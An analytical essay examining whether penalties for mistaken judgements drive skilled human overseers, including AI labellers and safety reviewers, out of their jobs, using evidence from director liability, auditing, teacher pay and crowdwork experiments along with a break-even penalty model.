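# Do penalties for bad oversight drive away the best human overseers?

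## The claim and the premises it rests on

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that an organisation must assign and train people to do, with the aim of making harm from the system less likely and less severe. For example, a senior radiologist might audit the scans that a diagnostic program has read. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Article 26(2) requires the organisations using those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. For sensitive uses such as hiring and credit decisions, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, after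 a postponement that Bauer describes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

Like auditors, referees and company directors, people who check machines sometimes judge wrongly and are sometimes penalised for it. The claim is that these penalties drive out skilled overseers faster than unskilled ones and make oversight worse.

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer with ten years' experience checks a medical chatbot's answers for a contractor. She approves an answer about a drug dose. The client disagrees, and the contractor docks her a day's pay, even though pharmacologists could reasonably disagree about the answer. She has other job offers and takes one. Her colleague, who makes more mistakes and has fewer offers, stays. This outcome is plausible, but so is the opposite, in which the contractor fines the colleague every week until he quits, while she tolerates a fine once a year and stays.

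### Terms

An overseer is anyone whose job or duty is to judge the work of other people or an AI system. An error sanction is any penalty someone imposes on an overseer because they think the overseer's judgement was wrong, such as lost pay, a lawsuit, a bad public rating, loss of access to work, or dismissal. Neglect is failure to do the work or follow its rules, as when a reviewer approves a batch of outputs without opening it. Overseers can avoid neglect by doing the job, but they will still make some honest errors however diligent they are. A false sanction is one imposed on work that was in fact correct or competent, as when a reviewer loses pay for approving a chatbot's answer about a dose and the answer was right.

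Skill here means accuracy on cases of equal difficulty. Raw error rates measure it poorly because managers tend to send the hardest cases to their best people. A specialist who gets 80 of 100 difficult cases right may well be more skilled than a novice who gets 95 of 100 easy ones right.

A law can distinguish error from neglect more easily than a court can. India's Companies Act of 2013 made independent directors, who sit on company boards to watch the managers, personally liable for wrongdoing that they knew of and consented to, or where they "had not acted diligently". In *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021) report that courts applied the law strictly, even though its wording appears to target neglect. The courts froze directors' personal assets and rejected appeals from directors who argued that they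 had no role in daily operations. A diligent director could reasonably fear being wrongly punished under such a law.

### Trying harder and leaving

Suppose a firm starts fining its reviewers, and a year later their average accuracy has risen from 75 to 80 per cent. The same people may be working more carefully, which is an incentive effect. The weakest reviewers may have left, which is a selection effect, meaning a change in which people take or keep the job. Or the best reviewers may have left, while fear made the rest careful enough to more than make up for the loss. We can't tell from the average alone which of these happened. Selection is favourable when it leaves a more skilled pool of people, as in the second explanation, and adverse when it leaves a less skilled one, as in the third.

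An experiment can separate selection from incentives. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) ran one with primary-school teachers in Rwanda, reported in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*. They drew lots to decide which local labour markets would see posts advertised with a small fixed bonus for everyone, and which with a larger bonus for only the top fifth of teachers. After hiring, they drew lots again among the 164 schools, so some teachers who had applied for one contract worked under the other. Differences between teachers who answered different advertisements but work under the same contract are therefore due to selection, while incentives explain differences between teachers who answered the same advertisement but work under different contracts.

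By the second year, the incentive had raised pupil learning by 0.16 standard deviations. The advertised contract did not affect the recruits' measured skill. The scheme offered a prize with no penalty, and teachers are not overseers, so the results are weak evidence about penalties for errors, though the two-stage lottery is worth borrowing.

### The four premises

The claim, applied to AI, needs all of the following to be true:

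1. Error sanctions change who takes the job or who keeps it.
2. Skilled overseers have a lower break-even penalty than unskilled ones. (The break-even penalty is the size of penalty at which a given person is indifferent between staying and leaving.)
3. The skill that leaves outweighs any gain in care among those who stay and any benefit from losing poor performers.
4. Overseeing AI is enough like the fields in which researchers have observed these effects.

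The premise that sanctions affect people's decisions at all is the easiest of these to check, and evidence on Indian directors supports it. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen found that yearly turnover of independent directors at firms on the National Stock Exchange rose from 10.2 to 13.9 per cent after the liability rule, and that early resignations accounted for the rise. Turnover did not increase significantly among inside directors, whom the reform did not affect. If the two groups had left at the same rate, the premise would have failed in this case. Other rules for boards changed in the same years, including a requirement for at least one woman director. The two researchers tested these alternative explanations and rejected them, though such tests are weaker evidence than random assignment would be.

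Penalties can affect recruitment and retention differently. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors*, by Masulis, Shen and Zou, studies a 1999 ruling by an American appeals court that reduced directors' liability risk by making it much harder for shareholders to bring class actions over securities fraud. Firms then recruited better independent directors, but only from among people with no previous exposure to such lawsuits. The ruling did little to help firms keep the good directors they already had. In India, by contrast, experts resigned more often while the qualifications of new appointees held steady. A study that counts only resignations, or only applications, may therefore miss the effect.

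It is much less obvious that skilled overseers would leave first. A skilled overseer errs less often, so she expects to pay a given penalty less often and is more willing to accept it. But she also tends to have a better outside option, meaning what she would gain from the best alternative use of her time, and that makes her less willing. In theory, either effect could be larger. De Quidt (2014), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, models a worker who accepts a contract if its expected value to her is at least as great as her outside option. He points out that the model cannot predict which workers a penalty will drive away without information on how outside options vary with ability and other traits.

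Bauer makes a respectable argument for the reverse. A client cannot tell from the finished work whether the human who signed off an AI system's output would have caught a mistake. A provider can demonstrate that ability by pledging to pay if the work fails, since a capable provider will expect to pay less often. The pledge has to be large. If the client can establish a failure only half the time, the pledge must be at least twice the loss to make the client whole on average. Where courts will enforce such pledges and providers can afford them, liability separates capable providers from the rest, which is favourable selection. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, models companies and has no data on individual overseers, who usually cannot spread a loss over many contracts as a company can.

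The premise is false if, under the same sanction, people who are more accurate on equal cases leave no more often than people who are less accurate. The evidence from India is mixed. Liability made directors with doctorates 6.7 percentage points more likely to leave, but it also made directors who had missed at least a quarter of the previous year's meetings 5.8 points more likely to leave. "Expert" meant someone with the right degree. Nobody had measured how well these directors detected fraud, and those with business degrees tended to stay. The pattern looks favourable among American teachers. Leaver and colleagues cite a study by Dee and Wyckoff (2015) of the evaluation system in Washington, D.C., under which low performers were more likely to quit voluntarily.

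Even if the best overseers leave first, oversight as a whole may still improve if those who remain take enough extra care, so the third premise requires a comparison of totals. Indian directors who stayed attended a larger share of meetings after the reform, up roughly 3.5 percentage points from the two preceding years, although their fees for attending changed at the same time. The study's best evidence for a net loss comes from share prices. When a firm lost one independent director and appointed another, the two announcements together raised its share price by 0.01 per cent before the reform and lowered it by 1.15 per cent afterwards. This evidence is weak, because the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level and investors may have taken a resignation as a sign of trouble inside the firm. If a body of overseers caught more faults in total despite the departures, that would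 refute the premise for that body.

The last premise extends the argument to three kinds of work in AI. Labellers mark, rank or correct the examples that developers use to train and test their models. Red teamers attack a system to find its faults. Safety reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a developer's case that its system is safe enough, as the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) did when it reviewed a section of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. The pool of safety reviewers is small. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and who hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

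These jobs differ from one another, and from a seat on a board, in three things the argument depends on: what else the person could be doing, who decides that a judgement was wrong, and what happens after that decision. An answer key can settle a labeller's error in seconds, but a reviewer's opinion that a catastrophe is unlikely may never be decisively tested. Some AI overseers also risk a penalty for disagreeing with the machine, whether or not they are right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a principle of effective oversight that overriding a system should not harm an overseer's career where managers measure throughput.

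The comparison with older fields would fail for any AI role in which sanctions rarely reach individuals, or in which skilled people leave at the same rate with or without sanctions. They may well leave for other reasons, such as the mental strain of the work. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12 per cent more mental fatigue, and such fatigue was linked to intentions to quit. A wave of resignations among AI reviewers could therefore have nothing to do with penalties.

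### Losing people and losing skill

Suppose ten reviewers each see 100 faulty outputs a month. Five catch 90 each and five catch 60 each, so the team catches 750 of 1,000. Then three reviewers leave.

| Who leaves | Reviewers left | Average catch rate | Faults caught per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 75% | 750 |
| Three strong reviewers | 7 | 69% | 480 |
| Three weak reviewers | 7 | 81% | 570 |
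| Three strong reviewers, whom the firm replaces with weak ones | 10 | 66% | 660 |

The headcount falls by three in both of the middle cases, but average skill drops in one and rises in the other. In the last case, the headcount stays the same and average skill is at its lowest. Losing people is harmful in itself, since seven reviewers leave 300 faulty outputs unread however good they are, but a firm can fix that labour shortage by hiring, while lost skill is harder to replace.

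In some professions, stricter accountability has reduced the supply of workers but raised their average quality. Kraft, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Teacher Accountability Reforms and the Supply and Quality of New Teachers*, found that high-stakes evaluation in American states reduced the number of newly licensed teachers and left more posts unfilled, especially in schools that already struggled to hire. The new teachers were also less likely to have attended an unselective college. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 brought inspections to American auditors, more than six hundred small audit firms left the market for listed companies. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, judged these firms to be worse than those that stayed, because they had more often avoided peer review or failed to comply with the inspectors' rules, and had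 received harsher reviews when they were reviewed.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, studied the same exits but judged the auditors by their clients' accounts. They measured how far reported profits depended on managers' discretion and how often companies later had to restate their figures. On those measures, the auditors who left were no worse than the ones who took over their clients. The two results are compatible, because avoiding peer review is close to neglect, and a firm can be slack about rules and still audit competently. If so, the inspections removed firms that disliked inspection, and their effect on skill remains an open question.

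Presence can be confused with ability in AI oversight too. Article 26(2) of the AI Act covers overseers' skills, contrary to Hallsworth's complaint that the Act does not address whether they will have the skills, attention or motivation for the task. But Bauer points out that a regulator can see that a firm assigned and trained someone, and cannot see whether that person would catch an error. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in place but lacks the expertise, time or authority to do the review. A firm could therefore lose every good overseer it had and still satisfy an inspector who checked only that the posts were filled.

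### What a good test requires

A study of the claim has to measure overseers' skill before the sanction applies, and preferably before anyone knows it is coming. Accuracy measured afterwards includes the sanction's incentive effect. It also reflects any change in which cases people will take, because an overseer who starts refusing hard cases will look more accurate without having improved. Using sanctions to measure skill is even worse, because if some are wrongly imposed, the departure of competent overseers who were sanctioned will look like the removal of bad ones.

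To test whether penalties drive away the best overseers, researchers should first have all the overseers judge the same cases, or cases of known and equal difficulty. They should then randomly assign who works under the penalty, and track both those who decline the job and those who later leave it. They also need to know what alternatives each person had, because otherwise a finding about one workforce is hard to apply to another.

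De Quidt's experiment, with 1,450 participants on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, meets the first two of these conditions. Participants first transcribed 50 distorted strings of text for flat pay, and he told each of them what percentage they had typed correctly. A few days later he offered them more of the same work, which they could refuse. He randomly assigned some a bonus for accuracy and others an equivalent penalty for inaccuracy. Because he already knew how accurate each participant was, he could compare the people who accepted one offer with those who accepted the other. Their outside options were whatever other jobs or leisure they had. Every string had a correct answer to check against, which the reviewer of a disputed drug dose does not have.

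## Who a penalty deters first: skill, alternatives and measured error

The standard prediction is that penalties for errors deter the unskilled first, because they make more errors and so expect to pay more often. The best-known evidence for this comes from piece rates rather than fines. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite moved its installers from an hourly wage to about $20 per piece of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Output per installer rose by 36 per cent on Lazear's first estimate and by 44 per cent in the published version, Lazear (2000), mostly because of a difference in how the log coefficient is converted into a percentage. Most installers worked under both systems, so Lazear could compare each person's output before and after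 the switch, and he attributed 20 of the 36 points to the incentive effect. Most of the rest reflects a change in who was working there, though the order in which Safelite switched people over may explain some of it.

After Safelite switched to piece rates, turnover rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month, but it fell among productive installers relative to unproductive ones. Safelite also penalised errors. When a windscreen broke because of bad fitting, the installer had to buy the replacement glass and fit it unpaid before taking any more paid jobs. So the best installers put up with a penalty for errors, at least when it came with piece rates that raised their pay. Lazear's data can't show what the penalty would have done alone.

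In a laboratory experiment reported in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, Dohmen and Falk (2011) measured the skill of 360 students in Bonn by having them multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers for five minutes. Each student then chose how to be paid for ten more minutes of the same work. One group of 120 chose between a fixed 400 points and 10 points per correct answer. Those who chose the piece rate had solved an average of 27.3 problems in the first five minutes, against 13.8 for those who chose the fixed sum. Dohmen and Falk also asked the students what they would have chosen had the fixed sum been anything from 50 to 800 points. As the fixed sum rose, the weakest students still choosing the piece rate tended to switch to it first.

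Some evidence on real liability also fits. *Does Malpractice Liability Reform Attract High Risk Doctors?* (Seabury, 2009) found that doctors with a higher risk of malpractice claims are drawn to American states that limit liability. *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that after a Delaware court decision exposed company directors to more lawsuits, firms added independent members to the committees that set pay. The new members had more degrees and certifications, or wider networks. People without expertise may have become unwilling to serve, as the standard prediction implies, or firms may have sought better directors to avoid being sued.

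Piece rates in the two pay studies gave skilled people a raise, whereas a fine comes out of a fixed wage, so a reviewer who never errs earns only that wage. Lazear's model shows why fines could lose good people. Under flat pay, everyone in the firm earns the same while other employers pay more for ability, so the most able workers leave. Piece rates bring them back by matching what they could earn elsewhere, but fines only subtract from the flat wage. The students in Bonn also all had the same alternative to piece rates, 400 points, while overseers' alternatives vary a great deal.

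### The break-even penalty

A little algebra shows how skill and alternatives combine. Suppose a reviewer earns *w* a month and could gain *u* from her outside option. She judges *n* cases and gets a fraction *e* of them wrong. Her employer catches each error with probability *d* and charges her *P* for it. She can then expect *n·d·e* sanctions a month, at a total cost of *n·d·e·P*, and she stays as long as

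*w − n·d·e·P ≥ u*

Her break-even penalty is the value of *P* that makes the two sides equal:

***P\* = (w − u) / (n·d·e)***

The numerator is her surplus, meaning how much better off the job makes her than the alternative would. The denominator is the number of sanctions she expects. As the penalty rises, the people with the lowest *P\** leave first.

Suppose three reviewers each earn 1,000 a month for judging 100 cases, and their employer catches half of all errors. On equally difficult cases, the novice gets 10 per cent wrong, the intermediate reviewer 5 per cent and the expert 2 per cent. They can expect 5, 2.5 and 1 sanctions a month respectively.

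| Situation | Novice's *P\** | Intermediate's *P\** | Expert's *P\** | Who leaves at a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have an outside option of 700 | 60 | 120 | 300 | Novice |
| Outside options are 400, 700 and 940 | 120 | 120 | 60 | Expert |
| All have an outside option of 700, but the expert gets hard cases and the novice easy ones | 150 | 120 | 50 | Expert |

With equal outside options, only error rates differ and the standard prediction holds. When options rise with skill, the expert still errs a fifth as often as the novice, but her surplus is only a tenth of his (60 against 600), so she leaves first. If her outside option were 880, her surplus would be a fifth of his and all three overseers would break even at a penalty of 120. On equal cases, skilled overseers leave first only if their surplus, *w − u*, shrinks with skill proportionally faster than their error rate, *e*.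 A better outside option isn't enough by itself, since the expert would still outlast the novice if her option were 850 and his were 400.

Evidence from India fits both halves of the formula. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen found that personal liability deterred independent directors more at firms with weak monetary incentives, where *w − u* was presumably small, and at firms with greater litigation and regulatory risk, where directors could expect more sanctions. Expert directors were also more likely to leave. The formula predicts this if their surplus was small enough, but the study identified experts by their degrees, not by how often they erred.

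The level of pay also affects who leaves first. Suppose the employer in the table's middle row gives everyone a raise of 100. The break-even penalties become 140, 160 and 160, so the novice is now the first to leave. The raise adds a sixth to his surplus but multiplies the expert's by more than two and a half. A penalty is therefore most likely to drive away an employer's best people when they were barely better off staying before it was introduced.

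Even small penalties can sort people. Lazear (2003), in *Output-Based Pay*, argues similarly about managers who propose new ventures to investors. If a manager knows whether a venture will make money, and the fixed part of the pay equals what the manager could earn elsewhere, even a tiny share in profits and losses will make the manager turn down bad ventures. Small penalties can sort reviewers in the same way. If all three reviewers could earn 990 elsewhere, each has a surplus of 10. With a penalty of 4, the novice expects to lose 20 and leaves, the intermediate reviewer expects to lose exactly 10 and is indifferent, and the expert expects to lose 4 and stays. But this depends on their outside options being almost identical. If the expert could get 997 elsewhere, her surplus would be 3 and she would leave too. In practice, a system of small fines and small premiums will mostly sort people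 by their other offers.

In the table's last row, outside options are equal and the expert leaves because of her case mix. She gets 12 per cent of the hard cases wrong, while the novice gets 4 per cent of the easy ones wrong. All her sanctions are for errors she did make. An employer that judges by raw error rates will think it has lost its worst reviewer.

### Further conditions that can reverse the prediction

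The formula assumes that employers penalise only real errors, that people care only about average earnings, that a sanction does no harm beyond the fine, and that people know how often they err. To see what happens when each assumption fails, we start from a case where the standard prediction holds even though experts have better outside options. Pay, caseload and error rates stay the same, and the outside options are 600, 700 and 850.

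| Change to the starting case | Novice's *P\** | Intermediate's *P\** | Expert's *P\** | First to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 120 | 150 | Novice |
| The employer also penalises 2% of correct judgements | 59 | 68 | 51 | Expert |
| All three are equally risk-averse | 67 | 94 | 112 | Novice |
| Each sanction also does reputational harm worth 0, 30 and 100 | 80 | 90 | 50 | Expert |
| The novice believes he errs 4% of the time | 200 | 120 | 150 | Intermediate |

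False sanctions make an employer more likely to lose its skilled overseers. If the employer penalises a fraction *f* of correct judgements, the expected number of sanctions becomes *n*[*d·e* + *f*(1 − *e*)]. In the example, the novice's sanctions rise from 5 to 6.8 a month, while the expert's almost triple, from 1 to about 3. The expert's rise is proportionally larger mainly because she had so few sanctions to begin with, though she also has more correct judgements to be penalised for. As *f* approaches *d*, sanctions lose any connection with error, and whoever has the best alternative leaves first.

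If everyone had the same outside option, false sanctions at a uniform rate would narrow the gap between novice and expert but not reverse it, as long as errors were more likely than correct judgements to draw a sanction. A reversal would then require the expert's correct judgements to draw more sanctions than the novice's. That could easily happen when the person judging the expert knows less than she does. A reviewer who spots a subtle fault in a chatbot's answer may look wrong to a client who can't see it, while a novice who misses the fault will agree with the client.

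**Risk aversion** makes everyone quicker to leave, but it doesn't change who leaves first if all reviewers are equally risk-averse. Suppose sanctions are rare and arrive independently, and a reviewer has constant risk aversion *r*. Then *m* expected sanctions feel as bad to her as a certain loss of *m*(exp(*rP*) − 1)/*r*, rather than *mP*. Her break-even penalty falls from *P\** to ln(1 + *rP\**)/*r*, which rises with *P\**, so the order stays the same. The figures in the table use an *r* of 0.005, which describes someone who would accept a certain 44 in place of a coin toss for 100 or nothing.

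The order can change if skilled people dislike risk more than unskilled ones do. Among equally productive students, Dohmen and Falk found that each extra point of willingness to take risks, on an eleven-point scale, made choosing the piece rate 5.3 percentage points more likely. Across all their treatments, 46 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men chose variable pay, and differences in productivity and risk attitudes explained most of that gap. So penalties probably select for boldness as well as accuracy. That would be a real drawback if, as one might guess, cautious people make better safety reviewers, but Dohmen and Falk used an arithmetic task, which can't show whether they do.

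**Reputation** makes a penalty more likely to drive away skilled overseers if they have more of it to lose. If each sanction does reputational harm worth *R*, the break-even penalty falls from *P\** to *P\* − R*. In the table, a public sanction does no further harm to the novice, who is unknown, but costs the expert 100 in future consulting work, so she leaves at a fine that the novice would tolerate.

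There is some reason to think such harms matter more than fines, at least for company directors. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) report in *Outside Director Liability* that outside directors have rarely had to pay damages from their own pockets, in the United States or elsewhere. If changes in liability still affect who serves, the explanation may include fear of damage to their reputation, the time and distress of being sued, or an exaggerated idea of the financial risk. Reputation can also help keep skilled overseers. A clean record under a strict regime impresses future employers, and the expert is the most likely to have one, which adds to her *w*. Which effect is larger depends on whether outsiders see clean records as well as sanctions, and on whether they can tell a hard caseload from an easy one.

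Overconfidence keeps unskilled reviewers in the job, because people decide whether to stay based on the error rate they believe they have. The novice who thinks he errs 4 per cent of the time expects 2 sanctions a month, when he should expect 5. At a penalty of 100, he stays because he expects to take home 800, but he takes home 500, which is less than the 600 he could earn elsewhere. The intermediate reviewer is more accurate and judges her own work realistically, so she would leave before he did, at a penalty of 130.

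Overconfident people may not learn from a few bad pay packets. In an experiment by Larkin and Leider (2012), reported in *Incentive Schemes, Sorting, and Behavioral Biases of Employees*, overconfident people were more likely to pick a scheme that paid disproportionately more for high performance, even though it reduced many people's pay and they had clear feedback on how they were doing. The simpler scheme attracted underconfident people who performed below their ability. *Beliefs and actions* (2018) comes closer to showing cause and effect because its experimenters raised some participants' confidence. Those participants then chose uncertain, ability-based pay more often, which left the less able ones worse off.

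Dohmen and Falk found a weaker effect. Once they accounted for productivity, students' beliefs about their rank had no detectable influence on whether they chose piece rates, though those beliefs did influence whether they entered a tournament. But these students had just spent five minutes watching a running count of their correct answers. An overseer whose mistakes come to light a year later, if at all, gets much less feedback on her own ability. All these experiments tested rewards for good performance, so applying their results to penalties requires a further inference.

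### A model in which threats drive out the able

The best-developed theory of how punishment deters skilled people from a job concerns politicians and public officials. The title of Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella's *Plata o Plomo?* (2006) means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels offered Colombian judges. In the paper's model, each citizen has an ability *a* and would earn *a* in the private sector, while public office pays a fixed wage *w*. Everyone who expects to do at least as well in office applies, and the recruiter, who can see ability, appoints the most able applicant. Without outside pressure, that applicant's ability equals *w*.

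The model then adds a pressure group that wants a favour. The group offers the official a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p* for refusing. Taking part in corruption lowers the official's payoff by *c*, because of conscience or the risk of being caught. The official gives in if *w + b − c* is at least *w − p*, so the smallest bribe that works is *c − p*. An official who accepts it ends up with *w + (c − p) − c = w − p*, the same as one who refuses and is punished. Since office is now worth only *w − p*, people with more ability than that don't apply, and the ability of the person appointed falls from *w* to *w − p*. If the group could only bribe, it would pay exactly *c*, office would still be worth *w*, and ability wouldn't change.

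The break-even formula shows how much this result depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, *u* equals *a*, and every official expects exactly one loss of size *p* regardless of ability, so *n·d·e* equals 1 and *P\* = w − a*. The most able applicants therefore have the lowest break-even penalty, because skill raises their outside option without reducing their expected loss.

The result holds even when skill gives some protection. Dal Bó and colleagues report that their results survive in a version where stronger politicians suffer less from the same attack. This follows from the formula, because the ablest applicant at a wage of *w* could earn *w* elsewhere and so has no surplus. Any expected loss, however small, is enough to put that person off. The effect is smaller, though. If people near the top expected a tenth of the loss, ability would fall by roughly a tenth of *p*.

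The link between ability and outside pay is more doubtful for overseers. Someone may be unusually good at noticing when a chatbot's reasoning has gone wrong and find that no other employer will pay for that skill. If outside options didn't rise with skill and everyone faced the same threat, *P\** would be the same for everyone, and threats would shrink the pool of applicants without making it less able.

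The better an employer can judge skill by other means, the less it gains from using penalties as a filter. If a recruiter has one post to fill and perfect information about the applicants, scaring off weak ones achieves nothing, because the recruiter would never have appointed them. If the penalty changes who gets the post, it can only be for the worse. A company hiring a thousand labellers whom it can't assess in advance may gain a lot if the weak ones stay away.

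Higher pay is one remedy, as in the earlier example of the three reviewers, but Dal Bó and colleagues argue that officials will be less able with threats than without them, whatever wage the public chooses. Higher pay may also increase the threats. *Plata y Plomo*, a study of Italian municipal governments, found that higher pay for cabinet members led to significantly more criminal attacks on them. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and criminal groups shifted from bribery to violence, according to the American Economic Association's summary. In the formula, raising *w* also raised the expected penalty.

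The Italian attacks show the biggest difference between the model and most error sanctions. In the model, the pressure group punishes officials who do their job properly and refuse a corrupt request. These sanctions are false by design, and an official can't avoid them by being more accurate. So we can't learn much from the model about an honest employer who fines reviewers for real mistakes. It fits better where an overseer's correct findings hurt someone who can retaliate.

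Dal Bó and colleagues report that during Argentina's financial collapse in 2002, banks found it easy to sue the central bank officials who regulated them. The central bank had two empty board seats, and its president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for its officials, partly because it was hard to attract distinguished professionals. Congress refused and Blejer resigned. This is what the theory predicts, but it is one episode during a national crisis, when a seat on that board had other drawbacks. Dal Bó and colleagues also report that guerrillas in Colombia demanded in 2002 that 463 mayors resign, and 222 had done so within two months. These figures show that threats can empty posts quickly, but not whether the better mayors left first.

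In the model, if courts throw out a fraction θ of false accusations and officials have a degree of immunity *i* between 0 and 1, a legal threat of *p* is reduced to (1 − *i*)(1 − θ)*p*. If courts reject 80 per cent of false accusations, a threat of 100 falls to 20, and half-immunity cuts that to 10. But immunity also protects officials who took bribes. It reduces corruption where courts are poor at telling true accusations from false ones, because protecting honest officials then matters more. Where courts are good at it, immunity can attract abler officials while increasing corruption.

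The decline can also reinforce itself. Dal Bó and colleagues show that if poor officials provide poor law enforcement, threats become easier to make, office becomes less attractive, and the next officials are worse. Something similar could happen wherever overseers judge one another. If experts leave, less skilled people decide who made a mistake, false sanctions become more common, and the experts who remain have more reason to leave.

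## Refusing the job: experiments with crowdworkers

Online crowdwork is well suited to studying how people respond to penalties because each job is short and anyone can turn it down. De Quidt ran his experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where companies and researchers, known as requesters, post small tasks such as sorting images or proofreading a text, and workers choose which ones to do.

### Refused pay and the approval rate

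The usual penalty for an error on Mechanical Turk is rejection, meaning the requester refuses to pay for finished work. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues describe the rules from 2012 to 2016. A requester could reject work for any reason, keep it anyway and ignore the worker's complaints, and Amazon stayed out of disputes.

Rejection also limits the worker's access to future jobs. It lowers her approval rate, the share of her past work that requesters have accepted, which requesters can use to decide who may take their tasks. McInnis and colleagues note that a good record gives workers access to more tasks and better-paid ones, while people who are new or do badly early on are shut out of much of the market.

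How much a rejection hurts therefore depends on a worker's history as well as her skill. Suppose a requester admits only workers with an approval rate above 97 per cent. A newcomer with 20 accepted tasks and one rejection has a rate of 95 per cent, and she needs 13 more acceptances from other requesters before she qualifies. One rejection would barely change the rate of a veteran with 2,000 accepted tasks. But a single requester can reject a whole batch. A worker with a perfect record over 1,000 tasks would also drop to 95 per cent if a requester rejected her next 50.

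Approval rates are a poor guide to skill. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019) report in *Boomerang* that they are often above 97 per cent, however good or bad the work is. Many requesters never reject even terrible work, because they don't want to deal with the complaints. If most bad work is approved and some good work is rejected, rejections have little connection with error, and the break-even formula then predicts that the people with the best alternatives will leave first.

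### One pay cut, two wordings

The penalty in de Quidt's experiment was milder and fairer than a rejection. The pay of each worker who took the second typing job depended on whether one randomly chosen string out of the 50 was correct. Someone who typed 60 per cent of the strings correctly therefore had a 40 per cent chance of losing money. Workers could estimate this risk from their score on the first job.

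He described the same pay in two ways. In one penalty version, the basic pay was $3.50, less $1.50 if the chosen string was wrong. In the matching bonus version, the basic pay was $2, plus $1.50 if the string was right. Either way, the worker received $3.50 for a correct string and $2 for an incorrect one.

People tend to mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, which economists call loss aversion. De Quidt's model predicted that loss aversion would make the penalty version less popular than the bonus version, but workers accepted the penalty version more often. About 42 per cent accepted the bonus version, and the penalty wording raised acceptance by about 10 percentage points (roughly 25 per cent).

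| Pay if the string is wrong | Pay if it is right | Accepted the bonus wording | Accepted the penalty wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $2.00 | 37% | 48% |
| $0.50 | $3.50 | 37% | 51% |
| $2.00 | $3.50 | 56% | 61% |

The most likely explanation is that workers looked at the basic pay and gave too little weight to what might be deducted. The penalty wording raised expected earnings by less than 10 cents, yet in a follow-up survey workers who had received it rated their offer as better paid. De Quidt estimates that an employer using the bonus wording would need to guarantee a dollar more to get about the same recruitment and accuracy.

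These numbers come from de Quidt's 2014 draft. The published 2018 article covers six experiments and supports the direction of the result. He found no evidence in any of them that workers disliked penalties, and in four the penalty wording raised acceptance. The effect disappeared in two experiments that changed which parts of the offer stood out, which fits the idea that the high basic pay was attracting workers' attention.

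The penalty wording also made people type more accurately, by 3.6 percentage points against an average of 59 per cent, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The gain was the same after de Quidt adjusted for each person's accuracy on the first job, so it looks like an incentive effect. The effect may not be dependable, because the gain was much smaller and no longer statistically significant in a second session, where he rephrased the offers slightly. There is also contrary evidence from ordinary employment, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships received sales bonuses afterwards or in advance, with the advance clawed back if they missed their targets. Their estimates are somewhat imprecise but strongly suggest that paying in advance had large negative effects.

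### Who accepted

The people who accepted the penalty wording had been almost as accurate on the first job as those who accepted the bonus wording. De Quidt estimates that the penalty wording raised acceptance by about 2 percentage points more among workers who were 20 points more accurate than others. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 points less to 7 points more. This leaves room for modest selection in either direction, but it is hard to reconcile with the best typists turning down the job because of the word "reduced".

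Less accurate workers were less likely to accept the second job under either wording, as the standard prediction implies. But every version of the second job paid for accuracy, so there was no flat-pay offer for comparison. Some poor typists may have refused just because they disliked the first job.

Higher guaranteed pay, however, seems to have attracted weaker workers. When de Quidt raised guaranteed pay from $0.50 to $2, accuracy rose by about 2 points in a simple comparison, but by about 4 points after he adjusted for workers' earlier accuracy and other characteristics. The estimates probably differ because the extra recruits were less accurate to begin with. With $2 guaranteed, the job could be worth taking even for someone who expected to get the chosen string wrong.

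In the earlier example of three reviewers, a general raise did most to keep the expert because she had the best alternatives. But when De Quidt asked his typists for the lowest hourly wage they would accept on Mechanical Turk, a rough measure of their outside options, their answers were almost unrelated to their accuracy (correlation −0.04). Other employers probably pay little extra for skill at copying distorted text, so adverse selection was unlikely to appear in this experiment. A pharmacologist who checks a chatbot's advice on doses has a skill that hospitals and drug companies also want, so the result may not apply to her.

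There was weak evidence that the penalty wording appealed more to people who wanted higher wages, but the effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only after de Quidt dropped outliers and participants with inconsistent answers. If the effect is real, it would count against the claim that penalties repel people with good alternatives, though high basic pay might attract such people for the same reason it attracted everyone else.

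The experiment's most important limitation is that it compared two descriptions of the same pay. An error cost as much under the bonus wording as under the penalty wording, so the break-even formula predicts no difference. The results show that people aren't put off by a penalty just because it is called a deduction. They show much less about what happens when an employer makes errors cost workers more or penalises people unfairly.

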